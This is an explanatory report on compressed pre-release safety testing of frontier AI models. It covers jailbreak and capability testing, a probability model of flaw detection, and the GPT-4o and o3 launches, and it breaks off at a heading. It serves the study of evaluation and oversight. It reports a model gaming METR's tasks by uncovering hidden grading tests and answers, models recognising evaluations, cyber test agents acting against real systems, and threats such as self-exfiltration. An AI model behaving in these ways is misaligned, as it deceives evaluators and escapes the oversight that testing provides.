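# Shortened Safety Testing Before the Release of Frontier AI Models: Commercial Competition and National Race Policy

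## What happens between training a model and releasing it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Before developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release one, their staff and a small number of outside organizations carry out pre-deployment testing. They look for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to block such uses. Since 2024, employees, testers and journalists have reported that developers compressed some of this testing into days to meet a launch date, most prominently for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3.

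Developers largely write the rules for this testing themselves. They set them out in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have built on them in their AI laws.

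OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical case. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds in each area. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

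### From checkpoint to launch

Training produces many versions of a model. Researchers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Along the way they save copies, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, "snapshots", and testing starts on these. Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots during training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. It then judges the risk from the release candidate and from the trend leading up to it. Early checkpoints also help testers prepare, and OpenAI (2024) described turning weaknesses in earlier checkpoints into tests for later ones.

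Capability tests are meant to measure the most a model can do. Using prompts, tools or extra training to bring out those abilities is called elicitation. Refusals are one obstacle, because if a model refuses questions about pathogens, testers learn little about its ability to answer them. Developers therefore keep a "helpful-only" version that also answers harmful requests. Some capability tests are sets of questions that a computer can run and score, but others need people. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had panels of specialists work through weapons scenarios with the model. It also paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts then graded the results. Extra computing power does little to speed up the recruiting and grading for such an exercise.

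In safeguard tests, testers act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found a jailbreak that unlocked the model's cyberattack skills after six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that outside testers had confirmed the fix. But UK AISI could not check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* attributes this to a configuration problem in the deployed version. The episode is therefore poor evidence of a hurried launch, but it does show how a government tester can examine a different version from the one the public receives.

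UK AISI belongs to a small group of outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length and complexity of the tasks an AI agent can finish by itself. Apollo Research, which began in London, specialises in testing for scheming, where a model deceives the people overseeing it or hides what it is trying to do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is UK AISI's American counterpart. Developers give these evaluators access to models before release but, as Transformer points out, have no obligation to act on their findings.

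The role of outside testers varies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes open-ended testing by independent groups, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on their own problems. OpenAI offers to pay all of these participants, whatever their findings, and reviews what they publish. METR (2026) gave an unusually frank account of such terms after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, and METR changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR asked readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

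The developer then reviews the results internally. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic, which runs most of its tests in-house, says the outside evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions. When it releases the model, the developer publishes a report on its safety tests, called a system card or, at some companies, a model card.

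Companies can release a model in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, announced a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, with general availability to follow within weeks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July.

Much of this work can overlap. In-house and outside teams can test the same checkpoint in the same week, and capability tests can begin while training continues. The later steps have to wait for earlier ones. Engineers need the capability results to know which safeguards the framework requires, testers need finished safeguards before they can attack them, and the advisory group needs results before it can judge them. A developer can avoid some of this waiting by assuming that a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help with known biological weapons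 and applies the matching protections without first establishing whether they can. Otherwise, if training overruns and the launch date doesn't change, developers make up the lost days mostly by shortening the final checks.

### Testing window and testing depth

The testing window is the time from when testers first get access to a near-final version of a model until the model is released. One launch can have several windows, since a company's own staff usually see the model long before anyone else, so a developer may truthfully describe months of testing even though an outside evaluator had a week.

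Testing depth is how likely the testing is to find a serious problem, given its time, staff, access and methods. A long testing period helps, but depth can fall in five ways, only one of which is a shorter testing period.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week, whereas the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. These evaluators fall back on public benchmarks and standard prompts because they have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Charnock and colleagues base this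 judgement on earlier reports and talks with experts, and did not run the same evaluation at different lengths to compare the findings.

Testers may examine an earlier checkpoint that differs from the version the developer releases, sometimes for good reason. In most of the human-run biology tests of Mythos 5.1, participants used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic considered representative, because refusals would have hidden the model's abilities. A developer can also give outsiders a full 20 business days by starting them early, but Charnock and colleagues warn that the model may change a good deal in that time. A longer test of an early version is therefore not obviously better than a shorter test of the version that is released.

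**Fewer staff or less computing power.** Five evaluators have 100 person-days in 20 working days, but only 25 in one week. A developer could in principle make up the difference by bringing in 20 people for the week, though some work, such as fixing a broken test and running it again, has to happen in order. Testing can also become less thorough when the team stays the same size, because the amount of work grows. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of harmful request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. A team that stops after a fixed number of hours will therefore miss more as safeguards improve, and finding no vulnerabilities will be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

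Two teams with equal time to test a model can reach different answers if one works harder at elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do, or has better tools for it. An evaluator who can only type prompts and read replies depends heavily on choosing the right prompts, while one who can train the model further on chosen data gets a more reliable idea of the most it can do. Even good access can leave results uncertain. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw reasoning, but could not produce a robust estimate of how long a software task the model could complete half the time, because the model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

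Developers sometimes skip a test or let the results for one model stand in for another. Anthropic says it may omit costly exercises, such as trials that measure how much a model helps human participants, for models that do not advance the frontier. OpenAI (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power per answer, and tests the Pro version separately where it thinks the difference could matter. Neither practice is in itself a sign of haste, and omitting a test does not always make testing less thorough. Anthropic, for example, plans to retire a test on evading DNA-synthesis screening because it doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether the designs would work. Readers outside the company can judge whether an omission is justified only if the developer gives its reasons.

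Publishing a system card late is a failure of disclosure, and it doesn't directly show how thorough the testing was. A developer can test for two months and publish late, or test for three days and publish on time. Until the card appears, the public, customers and other researchers have to use the model without being able to check the developer's safety claims. The delay also makes the depth of testing harder to judge, since the card is often the only public record of who tested which checkpoint and how. A card published on time may still need correction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on launch day, 3 September, and within three weeks the company had added detail about the limits of its alignment tests and corrected health scores that a misconfiguration had distorted.

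### Use inside the company before release

A pre-release test protects the public, but the developer's staff may already have been using the model for some time. Frontier companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to hacking, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A test completed in the last week before the announcement would have finished more than a month after staff first had access.

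Some of the dangers arise before a model has any customers. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists several, including a model sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers, and argues that pre-deployment testing does nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. In August 2026 eWeek reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing, so the testing itself created the exposure.

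Developers and lawmakers have begun to move some checks earlier. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was then four weeks from launch. It introduced an alignment test that Astra-based models must pass before internal use, and a period of restricted deployment before staff could use them widely as coding agents. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice all address risks from internal use. Some outside evaluation is also no longer tied to launch dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

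### Pressure from rivals and from governments

In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that, as it moved towards its next frontier model, it would need to add time for safety testing before major launches. In April 2025 it said in its Preparedness Framework that more frequent releases called for tests suited to a faster cadence, with deeper checks from time to time. The two statements are compatible, since quick automated tests can free up staff for slow ones, but the emphasis moved from adding time to keeping up with faster releases. Competition between companies is an obvious possible explanation, so the first question is whether it actually shortens testing.

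National policy may also add to that pressure. A frontier-first strategy ranks having the most capable models above a country's other AI aims, while an adoption-first strategy gives priority to spreading AI through businesses and public services. A government that wants its companies to lead has a reason to dislike delay, and its officials may say so. But it may also have security reasons to want a slower release, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 began at the US government's request.

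## What more testing time finds, and what it cannot find

A month of testing finds more flaws than a week does. Some flaws turn up within the first hour, and others take specialists months to find. A few will not turn up however long the testing lasts, because the tests cannot reveal them.

### A simple detection model

The following formula is an illustration with invented rates. Suppose a team finds a given flaw at an average rate of λ (lambda) per week, and that its chance of finding the flaw in the next hour is the same however long it has already looked. The chance that it finds the flaw within T weeks is then

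1 − exp(−λT)

where exp(−λT) is the chance that the team still hasn't noticed the flaw when the time runs out. An easy flaw might have λ = 0.5, which means an average wait of two weeks. A hard one might have λ = 0.1, an average wait of ten weeks.

| Testing time | Chance of finding the easy flaw | Chance of finding the hard flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 39% | 10% |
| 4 weeks | 86% | 33% |
| 26 weeks | over 99.9% | 93% |

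Cutting the test from 26 weeks to four lowers the chance of finding the easy flaw by about 14 percentage points and the hard one by 60. Cutting it from four weeks to one lowers the chance by 47 points for the easy flaw and 23 for the hard one. The drop is smaller for the hard flaw only because four weeks was already too short to find it reliably. If a model has ten flaws of each kind, the team misses an average of six easy flaws and nine hard ones after one week, and one or two easy flaws and about seven hard ones after four weeks. To have a 90% chance of finding a particular flaw, the team needs just under five weeks if the flaw is easy and 23 weeks if it is hard.

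The hard flaws matter because many more people start looking for them once the model is released. If a team of five finds the hard flaw at a rate of 0.1 per week, then a hundred equally skilled people working independently would have a rate of 2 per week, and an 86% chance of finding it in their first week.

Real testing differs from the formula. Testers need time to connect the model to their tools and repair whatever breaks. If that takes three working days, the chance of finding the easy flaw drops from 39% to 18% in a one-week test, but only from 86% to 82% in a four-week test. Testers also learn how a new model behaves as they work, which raises λ, and they can run out of ideas, which lowers it.

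### What staff and machines can speed up

Because the formula multiplies λ by T, a team that works four times as fast learns as much in one week as it would otherwise learn in four. Automation can therefore replace testing time if it raises λ enough, which supports part of OpenAI's 2025 case for tests suited to faster releases.

It does so best when the search splits into many separate attempts that a computer can score. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured in units of one Nvidia A100 chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. These attacks work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. About 4,200 such chips could do that much computing in a week. With the safeguards running, the best attack still got the model to solve 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards,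 the model solved none under the same attack.

UK AISI nonetheless found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its own testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Unlike a real attacker, it could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see in real time how the safeguards classified each attempt. The two efforts therefore aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a very large number of automated attempts can leave λ low for the kinds of flaw that a skilled person finds quickly.

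Access and experience can also raise λ. OpenAI gave four private testing companies a similar view into the safeguards, and it hires the same companies for successive launches so they don't have to start from scratch.

Other parts of testing speed up much less. METR's main measure of what an AI agent can do by itself depends on timing people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. If a task takes an expert 40 hours, adding more experts won't make it faster to time. METR can time people before a new model arrives, and can run the model's attempts in parallel. The delay comes when testers have to watch a long attempt fail before they know what to change for the next one. In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), for example, the Chinese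 model DeepSeek-V3 had eight hours for each AI research task, so each round of changes and reruns would take a full working day.

Trials with human participants are slow for a different reason. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. AISI scored the protocols against a checklist and had some tried in a laboratory to check whether the scores were reliable. With more staff, AISI could run more participants at once, but neither each participant's task nor the laboratory work would take less time.

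Testers can only retest a safeguard after the developer has fixed it. They report a jailbreak, the developer reproduces it and changes the safeguards, and the testers attack again. If one round takes a week, a one-week window leaves no time to check the fix. The private companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, 36 days before its general release, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. It also worked on the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. But UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones, and after several rounds it had found problems in every round it had completed.

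### How long it takes to break safeguards

UK AISI's records of expert effort are the closest we have to a measurement of λ. Its December 2025 trends report records a fortyfold increase in the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The 10-minute attack was already public, whereas the expert had to invent the longer one.

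The cyber results from 2026 are also measured in hours. According to The Decoder, UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks often took hours too. These figures can't be combined with the biological ones into a single trend, because companies defend some subjects much better than others. AISI found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how strong its safeguards are, and concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into its defences.

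If seven hours is a typical search time, one expert working a 40-hour week has a λ of nearly six, and a two-day test would find a jailbreak about nine times in ten. This estimate is rough because it rests on one successful attack on one model, but it suggests that skilled testers will usually get past the safeguards even in a rushed test. The remaining days matter for finding further jailbreaks, repairing the safeguards and checking the repairs.

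If safeguards became another forty times harder to break, the jailbreak would become a hard flaw. The same expert would then need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, to find it, and would have only a 13% chance of success in the first week. On the 2026 figures, cyber safeguards are still far from that point.

### How long it takes to find out what a model can do

Short capability tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. METR faced this risk with o1-preview, OpenAI's first publicly available reasoning model, released in September 2024. METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had evaluated, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

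METR had about ten days with the models. In that time, it improved the results substantially by making modest changes to the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work into steps. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The results were therefore still improving when METR had to stop, and they were a lower bound on what o1-preview could do.

Extra testing time can't fully establish what a model is unable to do. Testers know a model can do a dangerous task once it has done it, but a failure shows only that it failed with the prompts and tools they tried. To set an upper limit on its abilities, they have to try harder than later users will, or have advantages those users lack, such as a helpful-only version that doesn't refuse requests or permission to train the model further. Testers who have ten days have little chance of outdoing months of work by the public.

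In its early guide to testing AI agents, METR had hoped that a small, experienced team could achieve reasonable elicitation within a month, and warned that detecting and correcting a model's failures might take a lot of work. By that standard, METR had about a third of the time it needed with o1-preview.

UK AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and design of a cyber agent built on a leading model. The agent's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points over the previous best version, with the same underlying model. To succeed on a quarter of the tasks, it needed to process only about 13% as much text as an unoptimised agent. AISI says this suggests that current tests may underestimate what models can do. Two weeks is twice as long as some outside evaluators had for testing Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

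This is one before-and-after comparison, so it can't show how much a third week would have added. Results on SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, suggest that the gains can be much larger when developers outside AISI build the scaffolds. According to AISI, the best of these scaffolds raised average success by almost 40% over a basic set-up in late 2024, although that gap has since narrowed.

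Evaluators can reuse a good scaffold across models, which saves time at each launch. Reuse is less likely to help with a new kind of model, as o1-preview was. Some models are also unusually sensitive to the software around them, as METR found with DeepSeek-V3. Evaluators therefore probably need extra time most when a launch introduces a new way of training or using models.

### Where extra weeks add little

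If a test can't reveal a flaw, λ is zero, and a longer testing window makes no difference. This can happen because the test is too easy. In UK AISI's trends report, models had low success rates on the second and third of nine stages in one of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the institute had ever built. Rerunning a test that a model has already beaten can't show how much further the model's abilities go. The institute needs a harder range, which it has to build before the next model arrives.

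METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 failed for another reason. METR had unusually deep access, but it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In some submissions, the model hid code that would reveal the tests METR planned to use for grading. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated the model's cheating attempts. The higher figure is beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure. Excluding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because the exclusion left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based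 this on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities rather than on these estimates.

Another month of the same tests would have produced more attempts and perhaps narrower confidence intervals, but METR would still have had to decide how to count the cheating. It needed tasks without the loopholes that allowed it. Building such tasks also takes time, although much of that work can happen between launches.

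Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI reports that, in tests by Apollo Research, the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned them less often, so the published rates are a poor guide to whether newer models recognise tests more often. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

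Recognition matters only if it changes what the model does. If a model recognises half of its tests and hides a flaw each time, λ halves, and testers can compensate by testing twice as long. If it recognises every test, λ is zero, and testers need more realistic tests or a way to examine the model's internal workings. There is little evidence so far that models hide dangerous abilities unless told to. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not fall when Apollo gave it a reason to answer questions incorrectly. AISI reported in 2025 that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but it had not caught one doing so unprompted.

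More realistic tests can be more dangerous. UK AISI gave its cyber agents internet access because real attackers would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the pause, a longer testing window would not have helped a developer that wanted those tests.

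A long testing window also doesn't help an evaluator who can't get the model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so it has had some access to OpenAI's models.

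METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is probably necessary but isn't enough to make AI safe. It said crash tests suit cars because the main danger is to the people who use the car. An AI model can also be dangerous when its developer uses it internally or when someone steals it, and METR said testing before release does little about either risk. It recommended testing models earlier, forecasting their abilities before training and monitoring their use inside the company.

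The GPT-5.6 evaluation gave METR another reason to look beyond individual launches. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving in fairly obvious ways, since this suggested that the company would also notice worse misbehavior. But if a later model appears to misbehave less, it may be safer or just better at avoiding detection. METR says ordinary pre-deployment testing can't settle which is true, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes examining incidents inside the company and asking whether its agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them.

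### Telling a shortage of time from a shortage of method

Time is the main constraint if testers are still learning new things at a steady rate when they have to stop. METR was in this position with o1-preview, where a few more days of testing would probably have raised the model's scores. A developer is in the same position if it changes its safeguards just before launch and leaves testers no time to attack the new version. In both cases, the testers know what they would do next, and a later launch would let them do it.

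When another week of testing would only repeat an unclear result, the main constraint is the test method. Delaying GPT-5.6 by a week so that METR could rerun the same tasks would have achieved little. A delay long enough to replace the tasks might have been worthwhile, but that is asking for much more, and a developer could reasonably reply that better tests should have been ready beforehand.

An outsider could often tell the two apart if developers published the dates of testers' access and of each serious finding. Several discoveries in the last two days would suggest that testing stopped too early. A long final period without serious findings would be more reassuring, provided the tests were still hard enough for the model and the testers had kept trying new approaches.

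Evaluators improve their tests mostly between launches, when they write harder tasks, time human experts on them and close loopholes. Frequent releases leave less time for this work, so competition could make testing shallower even if each model were tested for as many weeks as the one before.

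## The reports on GPT-4o and o3

Most of what the public knows about shortened testing comes from two OpenAI launches, GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Newspapers broke both stories, relying mainly on anonymous sources. OpenAI rejected the criticism each time, but its own staff and documents support parts of both accounts.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In July 2024, two months after the launch, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week. According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. The Post attributed this to three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. It also reported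 that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

The best-supported claim in the story is that the evaluations took place within one week, because a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed it while defending the company. The representative, also anonymous, told the Post that this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson and the only person to defend the launch under her own name, said that the launch had been stressful for the company's teams but that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process".

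The two sides therefore disagree about whether a week was enough. None of the people the Post quoted named a test that OpenAI had left out, and the representative said he didn't think the team had skirted any. Employees had expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety process as an afterthought the first time it mattered.

The preparedness team knew that time would be short. In the weeks before the launch, it held dry runs so that testing could start as soon as the final model arrived, and it booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Without such preparation, set-up would use up much of the week.

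The representative also described a fallback plan. He said that he had raised the tight schedule in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if testers found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. That makes the party invitations look less damning, since OpenAI could have launched a model on the planned day whatever the results of the last tests. But the plan offered no protection against flaws that take more than the week of testing to find.

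The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which had to judge the results, that it would have only a limited time to analyse them. The Post's account suggests that GPT-4o lost some testing time and some review time.

GPT-4o's safety testing went well beyond one week, however. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes work by more than 100 outside red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They had access to successive versions from early March until late June, so they had been at work for about ten weeks when OpenAI launched the model on 13 May. Ten tried early checkpoints, 30 tried versions with early safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the two later phases.

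Much of that effort went into the model's voice features, which OpenAI did not release in May. Testers found that the model on rare occasions began to imitate the user's voice, and OpenAI built a separate classifier to cut off such output. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had postponed the voice release to the autumn because safety tests were still running. OpenAI thus kept its launch date for text and images but delayed voice, which it considered unready.

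OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. It rated GPT-4o low in three of the framework's four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. The framework allowed the company to release models rated medium or below. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's GPT-4o report to 7 August, so that report also appeared long after the launch.

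### Two former employees

Accounts of the GPT-4o launch often cite Jan Leike and William Saunders, but neither gave direct evidence about that week of testing. Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on the risks of far more advanced AI. Leike resigned days after the launch. In the fuller wording in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024), he described a trend over several years in which safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

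Saunders, a research engineer, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February, three months before the launch, so he can only have been referring to earlier products. Both statements come from named insiders, unlike the Post's main sources, and they make its account more believable. They don't show whether the GPT-4o evaluations missed anything.

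### Google's event and the lawsuits

OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google was due to present its latest work on Gemini, a rival family of models. The Post reported only that OpenAI's leaders had set the date. The claim that they chose it to beat Google comes mostly from people who later sued the company.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco County Superior Court on 26 August 2025, according to *Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Their teenage son Adam had died by suicide that April, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines allege that Altman moved the deadline forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who had asked for more time to red-team the model, according to Tech Policy Press.

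Lawyers filed several more complaints in November 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the plaintiffs allege that Altman learned of Google's plans for 14 May and ordered a launch on the 13th. Plaintiffs were still bringing new suits in June 2026, including the Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). All these claims about the launch are allegations in pending or newly filed cases, not court findings.

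The number of lawsuits adds only limited weight to the evidence. In the Carrier complaint, the lawyers allege that OpenAI compressed "months of safety testing into a single week", and they support this with the remark about the after-party, which they attribute to an employee. The Post, which printed the remark, described the speaker only as a person familiar with the matter. Ten complaints that quote this person still rely on one anonymous source. The Post also did not report that OpenAI had planned months of catastrophic-risk tests and then cut them. The plaintiffs may be able to prove that with internal documents or testimony, which would make the case much stronger.

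The preparedness representative said he already knew in April that the schedule would be tight, which fits poorly with a last-minute order to beat Google. But OpenAI could have picked the date much earlier with Google's event in mind, so his account doesn't settle whether the allegation is true.

The deaths are even harder to trace to the shortened week. The catastrophic-risk evaluations looked for dangers that could kill many people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They weren't designed to detect what happens when a vulnerable person confides in a chatbot for months. The Raines blame "deliberate design choices" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) and point to the model's humanlike manner and tendency to flatter. If OpenAI chose those features knowingly, more testing might have shown how dangerous they were, but the company would already have known they existed.

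The allegation that Altman cut red-teaming short is more relevant, because OpenAI's outside red-teamers covered self-harm and the risks of a model that seems human. The plaintiffs would still have to show that extra weeks of testing would have exposed the problem and that OpenAI would have acted on it. Adam Raine's exchange with ChatGPT began in September 2024, almost four months after the launch, and by then OpenAI could also have learned from how people were using the product.

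The Raines also argue, according to Tech Policy Press, that OpenAI built GPT-4o for long conversations, while the system card for the later GPT-5 suggests that the company evaluated safety almost entirely with single prompts. On this account, running the same tests for another month would have changed little. OpenAI has since moved towards the kind of testing the Raines wanted. For GPT-6 Astra, it describes evaluations in which no single message reveals that a user is at risk, so the model has to recognise the risk from the whole conversation.

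### "Just days" for o3

The second report came on 11 April 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o's launch. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary that Investing.com published the same day. OpenAI was about to release o3, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering.

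The eight people support the general claim that testing had become shorter and less thorough, but some of the sharper claims come from one person each. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, a current tester called the approach "reckless" and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious. A former technical employee criticised the testing of checkpoints. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke under his own name, but his point was that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

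The Financial Times compared these "days" with the six months that OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The comparison may exaggerate how much testing time was cut, because the six months covers all of GPT-4's testing, while "days" is what particular testers said they got.

According to The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, insiders told the Financial Times that testers had needed two months to uncover some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. The article is a brief summary and doesn't identify the abilities. If such flaws take two months to find on average, the formula from the detection model gives a one-week test about an 11% chance of catching one and a six-month test about a 95% chance. One late discovery is a weak basis for an average, and the testers may have found the abilities late because they received better tools or a more capable checkpoint partway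 through. Still, this is the only example in either case of a danger that a test lasting a few days would probably have missed.

The article also contained a more specific charge about the type of testing. OpenAI had said it would check for misuse, such as help in making biological weapons, by training special versions of its models on relevant data. This is an expensive form of elicitation that requires custom datasets and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from January 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after such training, but gave no equivalent result for newer models.

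Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, helped by automated tests. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for this sort of extra training, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. These replies addressed whether OpenAI had broken a rule, but the company did not dispute that the newer models went without the test. The missing test is therefore the clearest sign in either case that OpenAI left something out.

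OpenAI later ran tests of this kind on a much larger scale. It adversarially trained gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download and retrain, to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI says it changed the final process in response. OpenAI had a stronger reason to run these tests on gpt-oss than on a model it kept on its own servers, because users could retrain gpt-oss themselves.

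### METR's fifteen days

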